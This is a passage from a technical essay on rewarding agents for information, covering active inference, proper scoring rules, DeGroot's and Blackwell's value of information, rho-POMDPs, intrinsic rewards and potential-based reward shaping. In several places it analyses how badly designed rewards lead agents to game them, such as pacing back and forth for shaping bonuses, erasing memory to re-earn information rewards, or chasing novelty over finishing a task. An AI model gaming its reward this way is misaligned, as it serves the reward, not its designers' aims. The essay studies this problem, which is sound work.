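Van de Laar and colleagues tried another approach, in which the agent plans as though each future observation will have one definite value. In the T-maze, their agent plans to read the cue and then enter an arm, and it does not seek a cue that it cannot use. But it prefers a lever whose result is always the same to one with two equally likely results. Van de Laar and colleagues call this the informative choice, although the agent can already predict the result. This is a preference for predictability, which would also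 favour the dark room.

### The price of a nat

Wei's analysis shows where active inference sets the price of information. If a designer converts a reward R into preferences by making *p̃*(*o*) proportional to exp(λR(*o*)), then minimising G is equivalent to maximising

expected reward + (1/λ) × expected information gain.

The theory does not determine λ. The corresponding constant in Ortega and Braun's conversion did not affect behavior, but here doubling every reward halves the weight of information relative to reward and can change the agent's choices.

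In one maze simulated by Van de Laar and colleagues, both arms give a reward half the time, so the cue doesn't help the agent get more reward. The agent that uses expected free energy visits the cue anyway. It would still do so if the visit reduced its reward by up to 0.69 units at λ = 1, but only by up to 0.07 at λ = 10. In *Making the Environment an Informative Place*, a simulated agent that repeats the T-maze many times eventually stops consulting the cue, once it has nothing left to learn.

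The preference and information terms can be added because both are measured in nats, but this does not settle how much weight each should get or show that preference and information are the same thing. Similarly, a traveller can add the price of a ticket to the value of her time in dollars, but she has to decide how many dollars an hour is worth.

Expected free energy can rank options in an order that no utility function over the outcomes can produce. Suppose an agent can get a good outcome, with reward 2, or a bad one, with reward 0, and sees directly which one it gets. At λ = 1, *p̃* gives them probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. Getting the good outcome for certain has a G of 0.13. A gamble with exactly those probabilities scores worse on the agent's preferences, at 0.37, but seeing the result yields an information gain of 0.37, so its G is 0. The agent therefore prefers the gamble, accepting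 a 12% chance of the bad outcome to learn a result it could have fixed in advance. An expected-utility maximiser would never prefer a gamble to the better of its two outcomes unless it valued finding out the result for its own sake.

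## The decision problem behind each measure of information

For any well-behaved measure of information gain, we can find a decision problem in which the measure equals the value of the information. That problem comes with a utility function, so a designer who measures an agent's reward in bits has implicitly chosen a utility function too. Converting information into utility this way works better than converting utility into information, which Ortega and Braun tried to do.

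### Paying a scientist for her beliefs

*On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (Lindley, 1956) adapted Shannon's entropy into what statisticians now call expected information gain. The measure uses no utility function and was meant for experiments whose object is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world".

Lindley's student José Bernardo noted in *Expected Information as Expected Utility* (1979) that scientists rarely have a clear idea of how useful their results will be, so they can't easily follow the standard advice to choose the experiment with the highest expected utility. They can maximise expected information gain instead, but Bernardo proved that this is a special case of maximising expected utility, in which the scientist's only decision is what to report.

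A blog post that borrows the paper's title, *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, illustrates the problem with a trial of a diabetes drug. The scientist can afford only a few tests and must choose which doses to try. Afterwards, she reports a probability for each hypothesis about how patients respond to the dose. A *scoring rule* then determines her payment from her report and the truth. Bernardo assumes that the rule is:

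- *Strictly proper*: she expects a higher payment for reporting her actual beliefs than for any other report.
- *Local*: apart from a possible bonus that depends only on which hypothesis is true, the payment depends only on the probability she gave to the true one.
- *Smooth*: the payment has a well-defined slope as that probability changes.

Some natural rules are not proper. Suppose a forecaster's penalty is the gap between the stated probability of rain and the outcome, counted as 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who thinks rain is 70% likely expects a penalty of 0.42 for saying so, but only 0.30 for claiming to be certain of rain.

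The only rules that meet all three conditions are logarithmic. McCutcheon, in *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring*, gives a short proof, which goes back to a 1966 paper by Emir Shuford, Arthur Albert and Edward Massengill. Suppose there are three hypotheses. The scientist believes them with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ but reports q₁, q₂ and q₃. If f(*q*) is the payment for giving the truth a probability of *q*, she expects

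p₁ f(q₁) + p₂ f(q₂) + p₃ f(1 − q₁ − q₂).

If honesty is the best policy, this expression has its maximum where the report matches her beliefs. At a maximum, moving a tiny amount of probability from one hypothesis to another makes no difference, so

p₁ f′(p₁) = p₂ f′(p₂) = p₃ f′(p₃),

where f′ is the slope of f. The equation must hold whatever her beliefs are, so *p* f′(*p*) has to be the same number, A, for every probability *p*. A function with slope A/*p* has the form

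f(*p*) = A log *p* + B.

An honest scientist therefore expects a payment of A Σ *p* log *p* + B, which is B minus A times the entropy of her beliefs. An experiment raises her expected payment by A times the expected fall in entropy, which is the expected information gain. Any bonus for particular hypotheses cancels out of this increase, because a Bayesian's updated beliefs average out to her original ones.

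The constant A is the price of information, as the post *LMSR subsidy parameter is the price of information* points out (LMSR is a logarithmic scoring rule for prediction markets). One toss of the earlier coin, which lands heads with probability either 0.9 or 0.1, yields an expected 0.53 bits about its bias, so a scientist who earns $10 per bit should pay up to about $5.30 to see it. The price makes no difference when she chooses between experiments that cost the same, but it determines whether an expensive one is worth running. Bernardo's theorem does not set the price, just as active inference does not set the weight of information relative to reward.

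### Whether only the truth should count

Infinitely many scoring rules are strictly proper, so the theorem depends heavily on locality. The best-known alternative to the log score is the quadratic score, or Brier score, which sums the squared differences between the stated probabilities and the truth for *all* the hypotheses. *Expected Information as Expected Utility* concedes that locality is harder to motivate than properness.

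McCutcheon's best argument for locality involves a coin and a die, both of uncertain bias. Someone tosses the coin and rolls the die only if the coin lands tails. Amy and Beatrice both give heads a probability of 0.7, but if the die is rolled, Amy gives a six a probability of 1/3 and Beatrice gives it 1/2. Amy's probabilities for heads, tails with a six, and tails without a six are therefore 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, and Beatrice's are 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15. The coin lands heads. Amy's quadratic penalty is 0.14 and Beatrice's is 0.135, so Amy counts as less accurate because of her opinion about a die that nobody rolled. Under the log score, they do equally well.

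Amy's complaint is fair, but in her case neither wrong answer is closer to the truth than the other. In the diabetes trial, suppose the best dose is 10 mg and two scientists each gave that hypothesis a probability of 0.5. One gave the remaining 0.5 to 11 mg, and the other gave it to 50 mg. They receive the same log score, although only the 50 mg hypothesis could lead a doctor to give a dangerous overdose. Locality is reasonable when all wrong answers are equally bad, but not when some are nearly right.

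Another objection is that the log score is minus infinity for anyone who gave the truth a probability of zero. The economist Reinhard Selten complained that this turns a small misjudgement about a very improbable event into "an unforgivable sin". McCutcheon replies that the penalty is harsh only for complete certainty, because someone who gave the truth one chance in a trillion loses only about 40 bits.

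McCutcheon also proves that the smoothness condition is unnecessary if there are at least three hypotheses. With only two, locality rules out very few scoring rules, because the probability of the true hypothesis also fixes the probability of the false one. The quadratic score is therefore local for a yes–no question, and Bernardo's theorem gives no reason to prefer the log score in that case.

### From decisions to measures

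A report is one kind of decision, and DeGroot's *Changes in Utility as Information* allows any decision whose result depends on something unknown. Let V(*p*) be the expected utility of the best act for someone with beliefs *p*. DeGroot defines the expected information in an experiment as the average value of V after the experiment minus its value before. Good's theorem shows that this quantity is never negative.

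If there are only two hypotheses, we can draw V as a curve against *p*, the probability of one of them. An act with utility u₁ if that hypothesis is true and u₀ if it is false has an expected utility of *p* u₁ + (1 − *p*) u₀, which is a straight line. V is the height of the highest line at each *p*, so the curve is *convex*, meaning that it can bend upwards but never downwards.

DeGroot works out three cases:

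| Decision | Best act | V | Information in a change of beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a number and lose the squared error | The average | Minus the variance | The squared change in the average |
| Report probabilities for a log score | The true beliefs | Minus the entropy | The KL divergence of new beliefs from old |
| Guess the answer and earn 1 if right | The most probable answer | Its probability | The new guess's probability minus the old guess's, by the new beliefs |

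The last column measures information by using someone's *new* beliefs to compare the best act now with the act they would have chosen before. It does not use the change in V because that can be negative. Suppose someone is 90% sure of an answer and then sees evidence that reduces this to 50%. Their entropy rises by 0.53 bits, so their expected log score falls. DeGroot argues that they should not regret seeing the evidence or ignore it, because it showed that they had probably been too confident. For the log score, comparing the two acts under the new beliefs gives the KL divergence with the new beliefs first, which is 0.74 bits here. For every decision, information measured this way is at least zero and has the same average as the change in V.

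We can compare the three measures using the example of a geologist who thinks there is a 60% chance of oil under a field. A survey is equally likely to raise this to 90% or lower it to 30%. For the squared error, the geologist estimates a number that is 1 if there is oil and 0 if there isn't.

| Decision | Chance rises to 90% | Chance falls to 30% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
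| Log score (bits) | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Best guess | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The measures rank the two results differently. The results are equally informative by squared error, but the good news is more informative in bits. For guessing, only the bad news has any value, because the geologist would have guessed "oil" anyway.

DeGroot also notes that every suitably regular convex V comes from some decision problem. With two hypotheses, we can find the problem by drawing the tangent to the curve at each point *q*. Each tangent is a straight line, so we can treat it as an act. Its height at *p* = 1 is the act's utility if the hypothesis is true, and its height at *p* = 0 is the utility if the hypothesis is false. A convex curve is the highest of its own tangents at every point, so the best of these acts has expected utility V(*p*). For V(*p*) = −*p*(1 − *p*), which is minus the variance, the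 tangent at *q* gives utilities of −(1 − *q*)² and −*q*², the quadratic score's penalties for reporting *q*. If V is minus the entropy, the tangent gives log *q* and log(1 − *q*), which is the log score.

### Two tests for one patient

A doctor thinks a patient's infection is equally likely to be bacterial or viral, and has time for one test. Test X always gives an answer and is right 80% of the time. Test Y identifies the infection 40% of the time and otherwise reveals nothing. Which test is more informative?

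Test X leaves the doctor 80% sure of one answer, which lowers her entropy from 1 bit to 0.72. Test Y removes the whole bit with probability 0.4. Measured in bits, Y is better because it removes 0.40 on average, compared with 0.28 for X.

Now suppose the doctor must choose between two treatments, each of which works for only one kind of infection. Without a test, she chooses correctly half the time. With X, she is right 80% of the time. With Y, she is right whenever the test works and half the time when it doesn't, or 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 70% of the time. X is better for this decision because it raises her chance of choosing correctly by 0.3, compared with 0.2 for Y. But Y is slightly better by squared error, which it reduces by 0.10, compared with 0.09 for X.

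Suppose a surgeon would operate only if she were at least 90% sure that the infection was bacterial. X is worthless to her because it never makes her more than 80% sure, but Y is useful because it sometimes makes her certain.

The probabilities and the calculation in bits are correct in this example, but they give the doctor choosing a treatment no reason to order Y. Bernardo's theorem doesn't help either, because this is a yes-no question.

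### Which measures are possible

Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, call a measure of information *valid* if it equals the value of news in some decision problem. They prove that a measure is valid if and only if it meets three conditions:

- *Null information*: news that leaves beliefs unchanged contains no information.
- *Positivity*: no news contains a negative amount of information.
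- *Order-invariance*: when two pieces of news arrive one after the other, the expected total does not depend on which comes first.

Order-invariance rules out some measures that look sensible, such as how far a probability moves. A definitive test moves the doctor's probability from 0.5 to either 0 or 1, a distance of 0.5. If she runs test X first, her probability moves by 0.3, perhaps to 0.8. The definitive test then moves it by a further 0.2 with probability 0.8, or by 0.8 in the other direction with probability 0.2, for an average of 0.32. The total is 0.62. If she runs the definitive test first, X adds nothing, and the total is only 0.5.

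Squaring the distances removes the discrepancy, since 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25, the square of 0.5. The KL divergence also passes, since 0.28 + 0.72 = 1 bit. Frankel and Kamenica prove that no true distance is valid. A true distance is the same in both directions, and going through a third point is never shorter than going directly.

DeGroot cited Lindley's paper, among others, for the claim that only the KL divergence adds up in this way, and proved the claim false. Expected information adds up for every measure that comes from a decision problem, so additivity is not a reason to prefer bits.

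Each valid measure of information has exactly one matching measure of uncertainty, which is the information we would expect to gain by learning the whole truth. KL divergence is paired with entropy, and the squared change in the average is paired with variance. Frankel and Kamenica warn that the pairs can't be mixed. If we measured what the doctor learns by squared distance but her remaining uncertainty by entropy, the information she gained would not equal the uncertainty she lost, even on average.

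They also apply the theorem to the sale of information. A buyer pays a seller for each change in the buyer's beliefs. The seller must reveal everything within two periods, but can hold some of it back until the second. If the payment is the distance that the buyer's probability moves, a seller who could settle a question immediately would earn 0.5, but would expect 0.62 by supplying the equivalent of test X first and the rest later. Frankel and Kamenica consider payments that are never negative and are zero when beliefs don't change, and prove that the seller never has a reason to delay if and only if the payment scheme is a valid measure of information.

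Valid measures only make the seller indifferent about timing. A scheme that strictly rewards promptness in some cases must reward delay in others. Similarly, an agent rewarded for the distance its beliefs moved would gain by learning in instalments.

### The ranking everyone shares

Decision-makers disagree about whether X or Y is better, but they agree on some other comparisons. Suppose the doctor could also order test Z, which is right 70% of the time. She can imitate Z with X by reversing the result at random one time in six, because 0.8 × 5/6 + 0.2 × 1/6 = 0.7. She can imitate Z with Y by tossing a coin whenever Y reveals nothing. She can therefore do at least as well with either X or Y as with Z, whatever her decision.

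David Blackwell made this idea precise in the early 1950s. One experiment is *sufficient* for a second if adding random noise to the first's results reproduces the second's results, with the same probabilities under every hypothesis. Blackwell proved that this holds exactly when every expected-utility maximiser, facing any decision, does at least as well with the first experiment as with the second. Ginebra (2007), in *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment*, also calls this ordering of experiments the "always at least as informative" ordering.

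Blackwell's ordering doesn't rank most pairs of experiments. Adding noise to X can't produce Y, because Y sometimes makes people certain and X never does. Adding noise to Y can't produce X, because Y allows at most 70% accuracy and X allows more. Ginebra argues that any measure of information must agree with Blackwell's ordering where the ordering applies. Beyond this, information has too many aspects for a single number to capture, so whoever chooses a measure has to decide which aspect matters most.

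Even when Blackwell's ordering ranks one observation above another, the higher-ranked one is more informative only on average. DeGroot gives an example in which a number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 3 under one hypothesis, and anywhere between 1 and 4 under the other. Someone who sees the exact number learns nothing about which hypothesis is true two times in three, because numbers between 1 and 3 are equally likely under both. Otherwise, they learn for certain which one is true. Someone who learns only whether the number is above 2 always gains a little information, about 0.08 bits starting from even odds. The exact number provides more on average, 0.33 bits, but most of the time it provides less.

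One way to get a complete ranking is to consider fewer decision-makers. In *Entropy and the value of information for investors*, Cabrales, Gossner and Serrano (2010) consider only investors who would never risk losing everything. These investors choose among assets that offer no expected profit until some news arrives. Source A ranks above source B if, at any price where all these investors would refuse to buy A, they would all refuse to buy B too. Cabrales and colleagues prove that this rule ranks every pair of sources, and does so by expected fall in entropy.

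This is the best evidence that bits can measure practical value, but the ranking follows the valuations of one kind of investor, whose utility is the logarithm of wealth, because that investor is the last to refuse at any price. More cautious investors could still disagree about which source they prefer. The ranking also depends on what the investors believed beforehand, and Cabrales and colleagues prove that no ranking of this kind can avoid that.

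### Inferring a decision from a demand for tests

Since different decisions lead to different rankings of tests, an observer can learn about someone's decision from the tests they want. Suppose a surgeon at even odds would pay nothing for test X but something for test Y. X would move her probability to 0.2 or 0.8, so the same act must be best for her at both. Y could move it to 0 or 1, and at one of these she must act differently. By asking about more tests, the observer could find the probability at which her choice changes.

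Whitmeyer (2024), in *Can One Hear the Shape of a Decision Problem?*, proves that this works in general for a Bayesian with finitely many useful acts. Finitely many comparisons between experiments are enough to reveal how many such acts there are and which beliefs make each of them best. If the observer also learns how much more utility one experiment provides than another, for finitely many pairs, they can determine the utility function up to a payoff that doesn't depend on the act. Comparisons alone can't do this, because doubling every utility would leave them unchanged.

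Rankings of tests can leave out an important part of a patient's preferences. The bacterial infection might lower a patient's utility by 100 units, whatever treatment the doctor chooses. This loss does not affect which test is best, so it cannot be inferred from any ranking of tests. If someone discovered how to prevent the infection, the loss would become the main thing to know about the patient's preferences.

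A measure of information therefore corresponds to only part of a utility function. It determines how much better one act is than another under each hypothesis, but not which hypothesis it would be better to find true. Whitmeyer's theorem does not strictly cover an agent rewarded in bits, because the log score makes a different report best for every belief, so the agent has infinitely many useful acts. But the log score leaves the same part of the utility function undetermined, since Bernardo's bonuses for particular hypotheses also cancel out.

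### Knowledge without a known purpose

Some statisticians distinguish measures of information that depend on a utility function from those that depend only on beliefs. DeGroot concluded that this distinction is "not as sharp as it may at first seem", because even a measure calculated from beliefs alone requires someone to choose a V. The two tests support this conclusion. Saying that Y provides 0.12 more bits than X is no more neutral than saying that X is better for guessing.

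But a measure can have a matching decision problem that nobody faces. Frankel and Kamenica point out that entropy also measures the cost of uncertainty for an engineer who wants a code with the shortest possible messages and never has to report a probability. The same measure can therefore arise from different aims. A designer needs only the agent's beliefs to calculate an expected information gain, whereas the value of a test to a doctor also depends on the costs of each treatment and the harm from each mistake. In this sense a measure can be free of utility, although it still suits some purposes better than others.

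The best defence of measuring information in bits starts from Bernardo's remark that scientists can't say what their results will be worth. On this view, the log score suits a person who does not yet know how the knowledge will be used. *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein, 2017) provides a way to test this defence, because it works out how someone should value a belief before knowing which decisions will depend on it.

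In Levinstein's example, Alice must decide whether to take an umbrella. Her utilities are −1 for having it in the rain, −4 for getting wet, −2 for carrying it on a dry day and 0 for leaving it at home on a dry day. She should take it if the probability of rain is above 2/5. Every choice between two acts that depends on whether it will rain has a threshold like this. If Alice doesn't know which choices she will face, she can average her expected losses over all possible thresholds, giving each a weight that reflects how likely it is and how much would be at stake. The statistician Mark Schervish proved in 1989 that every such average is a proper scoring rule, and that nearly all proper scoring rules for a yes–no question arise this way.

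The weights determine which rule she gets. Equal weights for all thresholds *r* give the quadratic score. Weights proportional to 1/(*r*(1 − *r*)), which are about 25 times as large at a threshold of 0.01 as at 0.5, give the log score. Of the doctor's two tests, X is better for thresholds between 1/3 and 2/3, and Y is better for all others. With equal weights, Y is slightly better overall, by 0.10 to 0.09. The log score gives extreme thresholds more weight, which increases Y's lead.

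Not knowing the purpose can lead to either the quadratic score or the log score, depending on what the person is ignorant about. If it means treating all thresholds alike, it leads to the quadratic score and the defence fails. But a threshold of 0.9 means that acting wrongly is nine times as bad as wrongly failing to act. Someone with no idea of this ratio might give equal weight to every doubling of it, from 1 to 2, from 2 to 4 and so on, and likewise in the other direction, which gives exactly the weights of the log score.

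The weights behind the log score also have an infinite total, so nobody whose expected stakes are finite can have exactly these weights. Levinstein makes a similar point with the chance that a house will burn down. The difference between 1% and 0.01% matters a great deal to someone buying insurance, and the log score reflects this well. The difference between one chance in a million and one in ten million makes almost no practical difference, but if the house burns down, the log score's penalty is 3.3 bits larger for the lower forecast.

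The log score has a clearer advantage when there are many questions and nobody knows how later decisions will combine them. McCutcheon imagines two forecasters who treat the weather in New York and Tokyo as independent. One gives rain a probability of 1/2 in each city, and the other gives it 1/3 in New York and 4/5 in Tokyo. It rains in both. If we add the quadratic penalties for the two cities, the first forecaster does worse (0.50 against 0.48). If we instead score the four possible combinations of weather, the first forecaster does better (0.75 against 0.84). With the log score, the first forecaster's penalty is 2 bits and the second's is 1.91 bits by either method.

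This makes bits a good default for research with no particular application, but the case for them weakens once the designer knows something about the application. If an agent's findings will mostly help doctors choose between two equally risky treatments, the agent should be rewarded for running test X, but a reward in bits would lead it to run test Y.

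## What a reward for information must depend on

Someone who reads a page of a manual twice usually learns from it only the first time, so the information gain is positive for the first reading and zero for the second. The page is the same both times, so a reward that depends only on the state of the world must be the same for both readings. A reward for information gain therefore has to depend on what the agent already knows.

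Bowling and colleagues' general solution computes the reward from the whole history, which would require the agent to remember everything. A Bayesian agent can use its *belief state* instead, the probabilities it currently gives to whatever it doesn't know, because this contains everything in its history that bears on its predictions. If we count the belief state as part of the state, information gain becomes an ordinary reward that depends only on the latest step.

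### Rewarding a belief

In 2010 Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues, in *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards*, built this idea into the standard model of acting with incomplete information, the partially observable Markov decision process or POMDP. In a POMDP, the world is in a hidden state *s*. The agent takes an action *a*, receives an observation and updates its belief *b*. Its reward r(*s*, *a*) depends on the hidden state and the action, so its expected reward is

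Σₛ b(*s*) r(*s*, *a*).

This average cannot be used to reward knowledge. Suppose a ring is in one of two boxes, and a designer wants the agent to get 1 for being certain where it is and 0 for having no idea. An agent certain that the ring is in the left box gets r(left), so r(left) must be 1, and r(right) must be 1 for the same reason. But then the average for an agent with no idea is also 1. Rewarding the agent for seeing the ring doesn't work either because, as Araya-López and colleagues point out, a searcher can locate a hidden object without seeing it, by looking everywhere else.

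Their model, the ρ-POMDP, replaces r(*s*, *a*) with a reward ρ(*b*, *a*) that depends directly on the belief. One choice for ρ is minus the entropy of the belief, plus a constant that makes it zero when all states are equally likely. This rewards the agent for *being* certain, so an agent that has found the ring collects the full reward at every later step. Such a reward suits a guard who must keep track of a moving intruder. To reward the agent for *becoming* certain, ρ must depend on the beliefs before and after the action, as it does in *Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning* (2021).

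Araya-López and colleagues consider the objection that information is always a means, so a properly stated problem would include the decision it serves. They reply that designers often separate the search for information from its use, as in surveillance, where nobody knows what the search will find or how to respond to it. The objection is right that information is valuable as a means, but the designer may have no decision to put in the model.

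### Paying for predictions

We can also convert a reward for beliefs back into an ordinary reward. Matthijs Spaan and others proposed letting the agent predict the hidden state at each step, alongside its normal action. The prediction doesn't affect the world, but the agent gets a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. This reward depends only on the hidden state and what the agent does, and an agent that knows more can expect a higher reward.

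Satsangi, Whiteson and colleagues (2020) prove in *Exploiting Submodular Value Functions for Scaling Up Active Perception* that rewarding predictions is equivalent to rewarding beliefs directly when the belief reward is a convex function made of flat pieces. As with DeGroot's acts, the expected reward of each prediction is a straight-line function of the belief, so choosing the best of finitely many predictions gives a function of this shape. Conversely, for any belief reward of this shape, we can create one prediction for each piece, and every policy then has the same value in both models.

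The conversion is therefore exact with finitely many predictions only for rewards made of flat pieces. Entropy is curved, so an exact conversion would need infinitely many. Satsangi and colleagues approximate entropy for two states with tangents at probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. A correct prediction then earns about −0.36 nats and a wrong one −1.20, the log scores of a forecaster who may only say "30%" or "70%". The approximation is too low by 0.09 nats at even odds and by 0.36 at certainty. Araya-López and colleagues prove that such errors shrink towards zero as the designer adds tangents throughout the range of beliefs.

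A simpler reward of 1 for a correct prediction is easier to use because nobody needs to calculate the agent's beliefs. *Maximizing Information Gain in Partially Observable Environments via Prediction Rewards* (Satsangi, Lim and colleagues, 2020) describes training two neural networks together. One chooses which cameras in a shopping mall to use, and the other predicts where a person is. The first gets a reward when the second is right, so the designer needs recordings with the true positions marked.

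They also prove that, for *n* possible answers, this reward differs from negative entropy by at most log(*e* + *n* − 1) − 1 nats, apart from a constant. For two answers the limit is 0.31 nats, which is too loose to guarantee that both measures lead to the same choices. The doctor's tests X and Y differed by only 0.12 bits (0.08 nats), and X scores higher under a reward for correct guesses but lower under a reward in bits.

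Rewarding an agent for its predictions cannot reproduce a reward that isn't convex, however many predictions the designer allows. *Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning* includes a reward that the agent receives only when it is more than a certain percentage sure of a visitor's location. Suppose the threshold is 80% and the agent is 85% sure. A test that is equally likely to make it 95% or 75% sure would halve its expected reward, so it would refuse the test. An agent rewarded for predictions never has this reason to refuse, since it can ignore the result. Predictions also can't reproduce rewards for protecting someone's privacy, which fall as the agent learns more.

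### A second toss of the coin

In the earlier example, the coin lands heads with probability either 0.9 or 0.1. The first toss came up heads, so the agent is 90% sure that the coin favours heads. It expects heads on the second toss with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

| Second toss | Probability | New belief that the coin favours heads | Fall in entropy (bits) | KL divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
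| Heads | 0.82 | 0.988 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| Tails | 0.18 | 0.5 | −0.53 | 0.74 |
| Average | | | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The two measures give different values for both results but have the same average. *Adapting Behaviour via Intrinsic Reward* (2019) shows that the averages are equal for any exact Bayesian learner. An agent that plans with its own probabilities and doesn't discount will therefore make the same choices with either reward.

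A trained agent learns from the rewards it receives, and if its probabilities are wrong, rewards for falls in entropy and rewards for KL divergence can have different averages. Suppose every coin in the training environment favours tails, but the agent starts each time with even odds on whether the coin favours heads or tails. After a misleading first heads, the second toss is tails 90% of the time. Tossing again then raises entropy by 0.44 bits on average, so an agent rewarded for falls in entropy learns to stop after a heads and remain confidently wrong. The average KL divergence is 0.67 bits, so an agent rewarded for that learns to toss again.

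This favours the KL divergence, but KL rewards can add up even when the agent's beliefs end where they started. After a heads and a tails, the agent is back at even odds. Its entropy rewards add up to zero, while its KL rewards add up to 0.53 + 0.74 = 1.27 bits, even though there was only one bit to learn and the agent still doesn't know it. *Planning to Be Surprised* (Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber, 2011) shows the same effect in a simulation with 1,000 observations. The sum of the step-by-step gains rose steadily, while the divergence of the agent's current beliefs from its original ones went up and down.

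If an agent could erase its own memory, KL rewards for each reading would let it forget the page and be rewarded for reading it again. Entropy rewards would give it no net gain from doing this, because it would lose as much by forgetting as it gained by rereading.

### Adding up the gains

Before the first toss, the agent expects to gain 0.53 bits from it and 0.21 from the second. These add up to 0.74 bits, which is exactly the expected information in the two tosses together. The reason is that intermediate entropies cancel. If H₀ is the initial entropy and H₂ the entropy after two tosses, then

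(H₀ − H₁) + (H₁ − H₂) = H₀ − H₂.

An agent with a fixed lifetime and no discounting therefore tries to finish with as little uncertainty as possible, and has no preference about how quickly it learns. It can't expect to gain more than the one bit it lacked at the start, however many times it tosses this coin.

Other measures of how far beliefs move can reward an agent for learning less. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes an agent that can either learn four fair bits at once or learn only three of them, one at a time. If the reward is the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities of the sixteen possibilities, the first option earns 1.875 and the second earns 3. Frankel and Kamenica's theorem already implied that such an agent would prefer to receive its information in instalments, and here it gives up a quarter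 of the information to do so. Under a reward for information gain, the first option earns 4 bits and the second earns 3.

With discounting, the rewards no longer add up to the total information gained, because later gains count for less. Suppose an agent can either read a pamphlet now for 1 bit or spend ten steps walking to a book that contains 2 bits, but can't do both. At γ = 0.9 the book is worth 2 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.70 bits, so the agent reads the pamphlet and ends up knowing less. Sun and colleagues interpret the discount as a 1 − γ chance at each step that the agent has to leave. If the agent does face that risk, the pamphlet is the right choice.

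Designers can't always avoid discounting. If the coin's bias could be any number between 0 and 1, there is always more to learn about it, and the expected total information gain grows without limit as the tosses continue. Every plan that tosses the coin forever then has infinite value, so the agent cannot compare these plans.

Even when the total is finite, an agent that doesn't discount may have no reason to learn something now. Viteri and colleagues imagine a machine whose alarm will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. The agent starts with two bits of uncertainty. It can either find out immediately whether the alarm will ever ring or give up that answer permanently and just listen. As the silence continues, a listener becomes almost certain that the alarm will never ring, so listening forever also has an expected gain of two bits. The agent is therefore indifferent between the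 options, even though no finite period of silence could settle the question. With any discounting, it prefers to find out at the start.

Discounting also changes how information compares with other rewards. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs* (Cooper and Velasquez, 2026) adds expected information gain to the ordinary reward in a ρ-POMDP. The agent receives the reward for information immediately but discounts the benefit of using it later, so it explores slightly more early on than it would without discounting. Cooper and Velasquez give each nat the same weight as one unit of reward and argue that this removes the need for tuning. But they list the weight that earned the most reward in five of their environments, and in three of these it was one half.

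### Bonuses that cancel out

A designer who wants information only as a means would like a bonus that helps the agent learn without changing which behaviour is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found which bonuses have this property. The designer chooses a *potential* φ, which assigns a number to each state, and adds

γφ(new state) − φ(old state)

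to the reward at each step. If a robot in a maze gets a bonus for every step towards the exit, it can earn more by stepping back and forth than by leaving. With a potential that rises towards the exit, the robot loses on the way back what it gained on the way forward. Over an endless future with a bounded potential, all the terms cancel except −φ(first state), which the robot cannot affect. Ng and colleagues also prove that no other kind of bonus is safe in every environment.

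*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) extends the theorem to potentials that depend on everything the agent has observed. If the potential is minus the entropy of the agent's beliefs and there is no discounting, the bonus is exactly the fall in entropy. The KL divergence between the agent's new and old beliefs has the same expected value, but it is not the change in any potential that depends only on current beliefs. If heads followed by tails returns the agent to its original beliefs, the changes in such a potential sum to zero, but the KL divergences sum to a positive number.

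With discounting, the bonus has to be H(old belief) − γH(new belief), which is no longer simply the fall in entropy. Suppose an agent lacks one bit of information and γ = 0.9. If it learns the bit immediately, it gets a bonus of 1 and then nothing more. If it never learns the bit, it gets 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 at every step, and the discounted total is also 1. The bonus leaves the best policy unchanged because its discounted total is the same whether or not the agent learns. Potential-based shaping is therefore unsuitable for a designer who wants the agent to value information as an end.

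If the agent's life ends, the potential of its final state also remains as a term. In the earlier example with two levers and one pull left, a bonus for the fall in entropy led the agent to test the unknown lever for no benefit. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) gives a way to convert any bonus into a harmless one. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), the method in effect subtracts the accumulated bonus at the last step. The bonus from the last pull would then cancel out, so the agent would choose the lever that pays more. Lidayan and colleagues object that this is inappropriate when training spans many episodes, because what an agent learns in one episode is still useful in the next.

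Lidayan and colleagues propose a potential that has an upper limit and never falls during training. Once it has nearly stopped rising, the bonus can barely affect which policy is best. In one experiment, only one of 100 levers paid out, and the potential was the number of different levers the agent had tried. The agent tried more levers than it did without a bonus, then settled on the one that paid. When the bonus instead rewarded variety in the last ten pulls, the agent kept switching away from the paying lever. They count information gain among the bonuses that meet this condition on the potential, but minus the entropy does not strictly meet it, because it falls whenever a result makes the agent less certain, as tails did on the second toss.

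Most bonuses in use do not cancel out. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the usual rewards for novelty and curiosity are not potential-based and can lead an agent to prefer novelty to finishing its task.

### Rewarding the spread of visits

Some designers reward an agent for visiting many different states, regardless of its beliefs. In *maximum-entropy exploration*, which Elad Hazan and colleagues introduced in 2019, the agent maximises the entropy of its *state distribution*, the share of time it spends in each state, averaged over possible runs and usually discounted. This objective is a *general utility*, meaning that it depends on the whole distribution rather than on a sum of rewards for separate states.

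No fixed reward for each state can express this objective. In a building with two rooms, the entropy is highest when the agent spends half its time in each. Fixed rewards could make this the best policy only if the rooms were equally rewarding, but then staying in one room forever would be just as good. The reward must instead depend on how often the agent already visits each state. If the agent spends a share *d* of its time in a state, a small increase in that share raises the entropy in proportion to −log *d*, apart from a constant, so rarely visited states should earn larger rewards. *An Information-Geometric Approach to Artificial Curiosity* (2025) uses rewards based on these shares to connect maximum-entropy exploration with the older practice of giving bonuses for rarely visited states.

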